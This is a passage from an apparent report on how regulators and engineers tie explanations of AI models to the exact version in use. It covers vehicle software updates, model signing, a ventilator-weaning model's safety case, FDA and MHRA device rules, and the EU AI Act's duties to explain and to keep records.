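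Before delivery, the manufacturer must check that the update suits the last known hardware and software of the target cars. Renesas' *Securing Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* describes Uptane, a delivery scheme that divides the signing between two sets of keys. The manufacturer signs the software with keys kept offline and signs each car's installation instructions with online keys. Someone who steals only an online key can't pass off a new detector as genuine, but might be able to make a car install a genuine detector that doesn't suit it. Delivery records show which cars the manufacturer sent version 9 to, but not which of them installed it.

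The car's computer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with a public key it already holds. If both checks succeed, the files arrived intact from a holder of the secret key. Installation can still fail, and the regulation requires that the car then be able to go back to its previous version or enter a safe state. Two cars that received the same package may therefore run different detectors.

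A check at installation shows only what the car stored that day. Many processors therefore support secure boot, in which each program checks the signature of the next before starting it. This shows that the checked programs are genuine, but it covers the detector only if one of them also checks the weights before loading them. The specifications in Regulation No. 156 require the manufacturer to protect updates and stored version numbers, and to have a way of verifying that the versions on a component match the RXSWIN. They do not explicitly require a check at every start. Attested execution could provide stronger evidence of what the computer had loaded.

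Finally, an inspector can use the standard diagnostic port to read the car's RXSWIN, or its software versions if it doesn't hold an RXSWIN. For each update, the manufacturer must store the configuration before and after, the list of target vehicles, the purpose of the update and confirmation that it passed verification. Like configuration management in aviation, these records connect the approved version to the one in use. The required records don't include the software itself, so years later an investigator might have the hash of version 8 but no copy to run, unless the manufacturer had kept one.

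### Signed models and signed claims about training

A carmaker may also buy a model from a supplier, so that the chain starts in another company. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a general specification for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing software first writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each file in the model's repository. The signature then covers the whole collection, so nobody can swap one file unnoticed.

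The specification works with any model format and several kinds of key, according to OpenSSF. The choice of key affects what a signature shows about origin. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the recipient specifies the identity she expects and the provider that vouches for it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the command that checks both along with the files. With a self-signed certificate, the signer vouches for itself, so the recipient needs another source to establish whose certificate it is.

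The supplier's signature also stops matching the file once the carmaker compresses the model for its chip, as Liu and Tsai pointed out for language models. The carmaker can sign the compressed file, but an inspector then needs a record of the compression to connect the two signatures.

The signing projects next aim to produce records of this kind. Google (2025) described model signing as a foundation and planned to extend it to datasets and then to tamper-proof records of how developers made a model. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved a paper with the same aim, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). By July 2026, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) was promoting the specification as an "unshakeable chain of custody" for models, datasets and agent workflows.

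That description doesn't cover what happened during training, though a listener may assume it does. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, show what signed records of training could contain. The developer signs claims about the datasets, training scripts, software versions and random seeds, and binds them to the hash of the finished model so that nobody can attach them to another file. Before the model enters a trusted environment, a program checks the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. For example, it would quarantine a model from a public site if the signer's identity was missing and the file format could run code on loading.

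If a supplier signs a statement that it trained the pedestrian detector on 200,000 night-time pictures, the signature proves that the supplier made this statement about this file, but not that the statement is true. The signature would still help the carmaker hold the supplier to its claim. A cryptographic proof of training, such as the one ZKBoost offers for tree models, could rule out some false claims, but it would take much more computation. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a hidden trigger. Their proposal comes from a position paper, and they have not yet measured how many attacks it would stop or how often it would delay harmless models.

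### What the rules ask for in place of an explanation

Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to be able to tell the car's user, before an update is installed, the purpose of the update and any changes to the vehicle's functions. A statement such as "Improves detection of pedestrians at night" would be enough. Neither the regulation's specifications nor the information form for applicants requires an explanation of why the detector gives a particular output.

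The newer rules on automated driving cover the behaviour of the whole car. In June 2026, the World Forum adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

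Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding only if no more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires four things of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system;
- virtual, track and road tests;
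- a safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task;
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use.

In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that both texts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global draft sets no single performance threshold.

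A safety case is an explanation in the everyday sense, because it must give reasons why the car is safe enough. A manufacturer can support those reasons with test results and road data, without explaining how the model works internally. These descriptions of the rules include no separate duty to explain a model's decisions.

Japan's next proposal suggests that the June texts did not settle the matter. In October 2026, Japan asked the working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs lists the concerns as limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing them or finding the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then consider amendments, so a specific duty will not come soon.

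ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, follows the same pattern as the UN rules. Manufacturers that use it build an assurance argument from evidence about data, design, testing and operation. Explanations can be part of that evidence. The specification is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to explain unless a law or contract adopts it.

The sector therefore relies mainly on identified software, tests and recorded data. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering, to add provisions on software identification and updates. Regulators are also looking for better ways to monitor cars in use. The European Commission tested simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance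 to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. The drivers were human, so the score may not carry over to automated cars. Engineers could still use such an indicator to detect that cars follow too closely after an update, without having to understand the new model.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk, and an investigator wants to know why. She needs to know which detector was running (g, in the notation of the first section) and what images it received (x). Regulation No. 156 helps her identify the detector, but she depends on the car's recorders for the images.

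An event data recorder, covered by UN Regulation No. 160, keeps measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. Automated cars have a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make its data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, and let the car's display show when the automated system was switched on or off. These records can show who or what was driving and whether the car braked, but not whether the detector missed a pedestrian or the planning software ignored a correct detection.

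Images would help more. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to record them from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. If the manufacturer had kept version 8, the investigator could run it on those images and cover the pedestrian patch by patch, as with the aircraft detector's occlusion maps. However, a stored image may have a lower resolution than the one the detector received, and a small difference can reverse a decision that was close to the threshold. She would have to check that the rerun reproduced the original failure before relying on any explanation of it.

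She also needs to know which version produced the failure, and she can't determine that from an RXSWIN that versions 8 and 9 share. The United Kingdom submitted a proposal in March 2026 on the use of RXSWINs in Regulation No. 160, which could tie crash data more closely to software. To identify the version, the recorder would also need to store the individual software version or its hash. Japan has urged restraint about new recording requirements, arguing that the availability of more vehicle data does not by itself justify them. A better justification would be that an investigation could fail because nobody can tell which detector was running.

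## Medicine: a ventilator-weaning model and the rules for devices

A carmaker chooses the cameras in its cars, but the maker of a medical model has much less control over the model's inputs. These come from ventilators, laboratories and nurses' notes, and a hospital can replace its equipment without telling the maker. The model's advice can then change even though none of its files have changed.

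In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues studied a model that advises when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. They used explanations as evidence in a safety argument and stated which claim each explanation supports.

### The patients and the model

A mechanical ventilator moves air into a patient's lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube is called extubation, and weaning is the process leading up to it. If doctors wait too long to extubate, the patient risks pneumonia and other complications, but if they extubate too early, they may have to put the tube back, sometimes urgently. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built the model and cites studies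 in which extubation failed for up to 25 per cent of patients.

The model is a convolutional neural network (CNN) with 25 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood test results and ventilator settings. Every hour, it produces a number between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 means ventilation should continue, and a lower one means the patient may be ready for extubation within the next hour.

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The team removed many admissions before training.

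| Reason for removal | Admissions removed | Admissions left |
|---|---|---|
| (all patients on invasive ventilation) | | 8,860 |
| Not an adult, or died in hospital | 1,532 | 7,328 |
| A feature missing or clearly wrong | 4,643 | 2,685 |
| Extubation failed (249) or ventilation lasted under 8 hours (137) | 386 | 2,299 |

The team used 1,839 of the remaining admissions for training, 229 for validation and 231 for testing. The model was right 86 per cent of the time. Clinicians can't know in advance which patients will die or whose extubation will fail, so the model would be used on them too. The test set contained no such patients, so the 86 per cent doesn't cover some of those for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. The requirement for complete records also removed 63 per cent of the adult survivors.

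The preprocessing code turned each patient's record into one row per hour. If a feature had several values in an hour, the code averaged them. If it had none, the code copied the previous value or, when there was no previous value, the next one. A hospital can't use the study's preprocessing unchanged, because a live system can't copy a value that hasn't arrived yet. For example, if a patient's first blood test result arrived at 10:00, the training data also contain that result at 8:00 and 9:00, when a bedside system wouldn't have it.

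### What the explanations revealed

Jia and colleagues chose a CNN for its performance and explained it afterwards, rather than using a model that people can interpret directly, such as logistic regression. They compared six kinds of model by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The CNN scored 0.923 and logistic regression scored 0.827. This gap may exaggerate the CNN's advantage, because the CNN's design went through "extensive tuning" and the other models may have had less. The random forest, for example, scored 0.748, below a single decision tree (0.808), which a forest would usually beat.

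The team also had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in those cases, and a model could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network without these patients and one with them. Overall accuracy differed only slightly, but the networks disagreed about some test cases. In one of those cases, which the team picked at random, the network trained without the failures correctly predicted continued ventilation, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

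To find out why, the team used influence functions, which estimate how a training example z affected the error on a test case t:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would move if training gave z slightly more emphasis. Multiplying by ∇L(t) converts that movement into a change in the error on t, so a positive result means z made the prediction worse. Engineers can use this formula instead of retraining the network for every example they want to test.

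Three of the fifteen most harmful examples came from patients whose extubation had failed. The most influential examples from such patients were also harmful more often than helpful, so the team excluded the group. This evidence is weak because it comes from one test case. Failures also made up about a tenth of the admissions (249 of 2,548), so one or two among the fifteen would be expected by chance. The clinical reason for excluding these patients is more convincing than the explanation.

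For the chosen network, the team calculated feature attributions with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for a given input with its activity for a reference input. Here, the reference input gave every feature its lowest value in the dataset. The most important features, on average across all the data, were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking reasonable, and it agreed with a published weaning checklist. But a feature that scores near zero on average could still matter for some patients, so the ranking doesn't prove that the model treats men and women equally well.

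Finally, the team used a program called DiCE to generate counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whom the model wanted to keep on the ventilator.

| Feature | Actual patient | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous breathing trial | no result | completed | completed | completed |
| Pressure kept in the lungs between breaths | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | controlled | changed | changed | changed |
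| Oxygen in the supplied air | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Spontaneous breaths per minute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Number of other features changed | | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The smallest change found to reverse the prediction involved five features, which the team took as a sign of robustness for this patient. However, the examples show only that changing five features is enough. Ruling out a reversal with four would take a proof of the kind that De Palma and colleagues' algorithm looks for.

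In examples 1 and 3, the patient still receives pure oxygen and takes no spontaneous breaths, yet her record includes a completed trial of spontaneous breathing. These details look contradictory, and the model rates her as ready for extubation. Clinicians could use these examples to question whether the model relies too heavily on the recorded trial result.

### The safety argument

Jia and colleagues present their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a common type of diagram for safety cases. The table reconstructs the main claims and keeps the diagram's numbering. An asterisk marks a claim that holds in a hospital only if the model, data feed (the live stream of patient measurements) and preprocessing there match those in the study.

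| Claim | Evidence | If the model changes | If the feed or preprocessing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0* The model meets the requirement for timely extubation | all the claims below | loses support until engineers recheck them | loses support in the same way |
| G1 The development data are suitable | none yet | needs a recheck if the training data changed | still true of the Boston data, which may no longer resemble the hospital's |
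| G2 The choice of algorithm weighed performance against explainability | AUC of six models | needs new scores | CNN's advantage may shrink or disappear |
| G3* Training reflected the safety requirement | influence functions | influences need recalculating | excluded patients may matter more in the new setting |
| G5* The software is correct and gives repeatable results | none yet | tests need repeating | tests need repeating with live inputs |
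| G6* Performance is good enough | AUC of 0.923 | score describes the old model | score may no longer apply |
| G9* The model is robust | counterfactuals for one patient | smaller changes may reverse the advice | same patient may now be closer to a reversal |
| G10* The model uses clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT ranking, literature, clinicians' opinions | ranking may change | an input may no longer contain what its name says |

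Two further claims, G11 and G13, state that the team chose suitable explanation methods. These would mostly still hold after a change, although DeepLIFT works only on neural networks and its reference input depends on the data.

The diagram identifies the model only as "CNN model". The two papers give its AUC as 0.923 and 0.94. A version number or hash beside each figure would show whether both figures describe the same trained network. Jia and colleagues advise engineers to produce new explanations whenever they update the model. But a hospital that buys new ventilators hasn't updated the model, so this advice wouldn't prompt anyone to check the last column.

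Suppose a hospital mistakenly installed the study's network trained with the extubation failures instead of the approved one. The two networks are so similar in accuracy that an overall test might not reveal the mistake, but the installed network would have classified the test patient as ready for extubation, while the approved one classified the patient as not ready. The influence functions and the DeepLIFT ranking would describe the approved network, not the one in use.

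A changed data feed can do similar damage. The study records oxygen as a percentage, such as 40. If new ventilators send 0.4 instead, the model receives a value far below anything a real patient breathes. Manufacturers also use different names for ventilator modes, so the hospital may need a conversion table, and one wrong entry would corrupt the model's third most important feature. Checking a hash of the weights would not detect either error, because the weights would be unchanged.

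Differences in preprocessing can change a model's advice for the same patient, even when its weights stay the same. Suppose a nurse lowers a patient's oxygen from 100 to 40 per cent, and the hour contains one reading of each. The study's code gives the model the average, 70 per cent, which the patient never breathed. A bedside system that uses the latest reading gives it 40 per cent.

G5, which covers correct and repeatable software, is the natural place to deal with all this. Jia and colleagues left it undeveloped and see no role for explanations in it. An engineer could add a narrower claim to G5 that the hospital's complete system gives the same outputs as the studied one. She could support it by comparing hashes of the weights and preprocessing code, and by running recorded patient hours through both systems. She would also need to check live readings against the ventilators' displays,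 because replayed records wouldn't reveal a fault in the feed.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations have "a valuable role" in safety assurance but are not sufficient. They list other methods that engineers need, such as checking program code for errors and proving properties of the network mathematically, and say approval will often require clinical trials. Nobody had used the model on patients at the time of the study.

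### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommended thorough validation of the model instead. As Jia and colleagues put it, the methods describe a model's behaviour without evaluating whether that behaviour is right.

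For example, an attribution might show that heavy sedation pushed the model towards keeping the 78-year-old on the ventilator. Even if the attribution is faithful to the model, the doctor still has to decide whether the sedation is a good enough reason. If she disagrees with the model, the attribution doesn't settle whether her judgment or the model's output is right, and if she already agrees, it may make her more confident without giving her new evidence about the patient.

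Jia and colleagues accept the criticism but think it unrealistic to expect an explanation to supply the judgement as well. They see the explanation as something for the clinician to judge. They cite research in which clinicians said they needed to know which features drove a prediction, especially one that conflicted with their own opinion.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more radical criticism. She argues that an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" somewhere, since a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary, and she recommends models that people can interpret directly. Jia and colleagues would prefer such a model if it performed as well, but theirs didn't. Their reply depends on how fair their comparison of the six models was.

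The objection about individual patients is strong when a doctor treats a plausible attribution as a reason to remove the tube. It is weaker during development, when engineers use explanations to look for faults and can follow up with other tests. If the oxygen values in examples 1 and 3 turn out to be harmless, the team has lost only a little time. Relying on the clinicians' approval of the DeepLIFT ranking is less secure, because the approval is used to support a claim directly instead of prompting further tests.

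### Explanations in a safety file

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for deciding whether a system's explanations are good enough. The main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and engineers fill in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. They then have to support three claims:

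- **Right method:** it provides the kind of explanation required and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can look at the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful because the map is part of the system. The map doesn't show how either network reaches its result, so a clinician could see a correct map and still not know why the diagnosis was wrong.

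The map has an advantage over the DeepLIFT ranking, though, because the running system produces it for each patient. If the hospital installs a new version, clinicians automatically see its maps. The pattern has no separate claim that the explained model is the one in use, but engineers could add one under "right method".

Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* where such evidence should go in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two NHS standards already require safety files for health software, DCB0129 from manufacturers and DCB0160 from the organisations that deploy their products. Neither defines what evidence of interpretability an AI system needs. Gigiu would add explanations to the existing documents at five points.

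| Stage | Explanation evidence | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | overall feature rankings | hazard log |
| Validation | explanations of individual cases | clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | clinicians' reviews of the explanations | clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | summary linking explanations to the safety argument | clinical safety case |
| Monitoring in use | changes in explanations over time | surveillance plan and reports |

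Gigiu illustrates the process with an invented early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP values show that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance measured in the blood. The safety officer records a new hazard because the model could miss unusual cases. Developers add data and retrain the model, and new explanations show that the weighting is better balanced. After release, staff regularly check whether the ranking of inputs has shifted.

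The proposal also says developers should keep every explanation under version control and link it to a hash of the model or the data. The hospital would still have to compare the hash with its installed file. The two NHS standards suggest a way to divide the work, in which the manufacturer records the hash in its file and the hospital records the comparison in its own.

Hashes would also help explain a shift in the ranking during monitoring. If the hashes of the weights and preprocessing code haven't changed, the likely causes are different patients or a changed feed. The explanation method's own randomness could also be responsible, as the earlier experiments on explanation stability showed, and Gigiu recommends reporting how stable each explanation is. He treats explanations as supporting evidence that can't replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework is still a concept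 that no hospital has tried in live use.

### The device rules in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. According to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that the software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns, and that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The second is the closest thing to a duty to explain, but it is only a condition for exemption. The weaning model might not qualify, because its hourly measurements could count as a pattern. If they do, even an excellent explanation wouldn't exempt it.

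For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing the whole lifecycle, including transparency and bias. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to issue a final version, which is on the B-list of its guidance priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Following an FDA workshop, Jia and colleagues treat explainability as only one part of transparency. A manufacturer can disclose a model's purpose, training data and error rates without explaining any single output.

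In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it will make to a device and how it will assess them. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application each time. For example, the maker of the weaning model might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if its AUC stays above 0.90. The FDA would have approved the procedure rather than each version. A retrained version would need a new DeepLIFT ranking only if the manufacturer and the FDA had made that part of the assessment.

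These plans have a basis in law, and the device must remain safe and effective after each change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The detailed guidance of August 2025 isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". An earlier final version, from December 2024, added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals. Version control connects a ranking to the network it describes, so it may matter more for explanations than the guidance on transparency does.

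The FDA traditionally handled cybersecurity through its quality rules and guidance. Congress has since required makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws and list their software components. These requirements make tampering with an installed model less likely, but a component list might name the library that runs the model without identifying its weights.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested the existing rules in a programme called the AI Airlock. Its second phase examined seven AI technologies between April 2025 and March 2026, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). An earlier workshop produced MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, which presents explainability as important for trust and reducing harm to patients. But MHRA's *AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* states that the workshop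 documents "are not formal guidance", so they create no duty to explain.

The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, to an extent that suits each device's purpose and risks. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that the performance of AI devices in radiology has mostly not been checked continuously and systematically. In its example, a model may perform worse on new images after a hospital replaces its MRI scanner with one that has a stronger magnet. The AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices.

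| Rule | Status | Requires an explanation? | Fixes the version in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | law | only as a condition of exemption | no |
| US guidance on the AI lifecycle | draft, not binding | recommends transparency | creates no binding duty |
| US change control plans | law, with non-binding guidance | no | limits changes made without a new application |
| US cybersecurity duties | law and guidance | no | helps protect the installed version |
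| UK AI Airlock workshop reports | not formal guidance | no | no |
| EU device regulation: follow-up after sale | law | no | may reveal a change in performance |

None of these rules requires the weaning model's maker to explain each piece of advice to a doctor. The change control plans come closest to keeping the model at a fixed version, though their purpose is to allow orderly changes. In August 2026, the FDA was still seeking comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as competency-based.

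### What the approval documents contain

A study after a device is sold could reveal that a new scanner or ventilator has made its model perform worse, but approval documents seldom include one. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found a prospective post-market study in 62 of them (9.0 per cent).

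The figure measures what the summaries contain. It doesn't show that the other 91 per cent of devices went unmonitored, since a company can start a study later or never publish it. It also doesn't measure whether anyone explained the models or checked which versions hospitals were running.

For a newer census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials and published results on devices authorised up to December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that they linked 2.5 per cent of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three. The 2.5 per cent doesn't show a decline from the earlier review's 9.0 per cent, which was based on post-market studies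 in approval summaries rather than registered trials.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8 per cent of devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. But some failures may go unrecorded. If a hospital's new ventilators made a weaning model's advice worse, staff might blame the failed extubations on the patients' illness and never report the model.

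Muralidharan and colleagues also found that only 219 of the 692 summaries gave information on the underlying machine-learning technique. For the other 473 devices, a hospital couldn't learn from the summary what kind of model the FDA had authorised, and would have to ask the manufacturer which version it had installed.

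## The EU AI Act: duties to explain and duties to control the system

A hospital can't learn from an American approval summary which model it has bought. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to document the system's version, and it gives some people a right to have a decision explained. But it doesn't require proof that the system explained is the one that made the decision.

The Act came into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit. The second is AI that affects the safety of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices, cars and aircraft. The Act calls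 the company that develops and sells a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

### Who is owed an explanation

| Provision | Who benefits | What they must get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | deployer | a system transparent enough to interpret, with instructions |
| Article 14 | people who oversee the system in use | the means to interpret its output correctly and to override it |
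| Article 86 | person affected by a decision | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the features of the system that help explain its output, so a provider whose system has no such features has nothing to describe. The article doesn't prescribe attributions, counterfactuals or any other explanation method.

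A deployer could reasonably argue that instructions written for version 1 are no longer correct once version 3 is running. That reading would only require the provider to rewrite the instructions, without requiring anyone to show which version the deployer had installed.

Oversight raises the same problem while the system is running. Suppose a recruiter sees a chart of feature attributions beside each applicant's score, but the software computes the chart from a stored copy of version 1 of the model while version 3 produces the scores. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able "to correctly interpret" the output, which the recruiter can't do with the wrong chart. The provider has arguably broken this duty, but the article doesn't require anyone to check for such a mismatch.

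The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* concerns a particular past decision, so it comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model version used in that decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only if the affected person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

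The recital behind this right, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An account of version 3 is a poor basis for contesting a refusal by version 1, so a court might hold that the deployer has to explain the version it used. But recitals aren't binding on their own, and neither text requires evidence of the version, so the person refused may be unable to check which version the explanation describes. The recital also limits the right to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article doesn't contain that word. A deployer whose staff make the final choice may therefore dispute whether it has to give an explanation.

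*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) argues that compliance work needs "introspective" explanations, which come from the same process that produced the decision. It calls explanations from any other source post-hoc rationalisations, and warns that users may be unable to tell the difference. By that definition, an explanation from version 3 of a model is a rationalisation of version 1's decision, even if it describes version 3 perfectly. Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the Act don't distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

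Article 86 also leaves out most of the safety-critical systems discussed so far. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so the patient on the ventilator would have no right to an explanation under it unless the model also had a use listed there. Within Annex III, it excludes critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household that lost electricity because of a model's output couldn't use Article 86 to find out why.

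### What companies must record and control

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to state "the version of the system reflecting its relation to previous versions", along with the versions of relevant software and firmware. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and available for ten years. This resembles configuration management, but the annex doesn't require a hash, and a documented version number doesn't prove which file is running. The documentation is also meant for authorities and assessment bodies, not for the person who wants an explanation.

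Logs could show which version of a model produced a given output. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use and the input data that produced a match, but not the model's version.

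For all other systems, aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to log. The guide suggests unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. Logging the model's version and hash would serve the article's purposes well, but a provider could omit both and still argue that its logs were adequate.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter its outputs. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a system can meet the cybersecurity requirement by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on digital products, which requires manufacturers to protect programs and configuration against unauthorised changes. These duties make it less likely that an attacker has swapped the model, but they offer little protection if the provider itself runs a different version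 from the one it explains, because the provider authorised the change.

The Act does limit changes by the provider. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Planned changes don't require a new assessment, but the instructions must list them. As with American change control plans, a provider could therefore retrain a model every quarter under a single assessment.

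After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan for this monitoring. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The template could recommend recording the version with every result.

### Dates of application

The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

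| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | the Act in general, including the chapter that contains Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | requirements and duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | the same for high-risk systems in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The requirements in the second and third rows include documentation, logging, transparency, oversight and cybersecurity. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendments didn't postpone that chapter. On a literal reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026, 16 months before anyone must keep the logs that would support it.

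The right probably has little effect in practice yet. Article 111 exempts systems already in use before the date the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after it. Every Annex III system running today will have been in use before that date. If one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same.

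The amendments don't settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design. If it doesn't, a private employer could regularly retrain a hiring model from 2027 and keep using it for years without ever having to log or explain its decisions under the Act.

### A decision disputed after eight months

Suppose an employer starts using a new hiring system in January 2028, so the exemption doesn't apply. On 14 February, version 1 gives an applicant a score of 0.48, below the threshold of 0.50, and a recruiter rejects her. The provider installs version 2 in May and version 3 in August. On 14 October, the applicant asks for an explanation.

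The employer runs version 3 on her application and gets 0.53. As in Han's credit experiment, the new version can't explain the old refusal. To do that, the employer needs these records:

| Record | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Time of the decision and the score | can be inferred from the logging duty |
| Version that produced the score | versions required in the documentation, but not expressly in each log entry |
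| Hash linking that version to a file | left to standards or the provider's choice |
| Weights of version 1 | no express duty to keep them |
| Preprocessing code and threshold used that day | documentation must describe the design, but no express duty to keep the old code |
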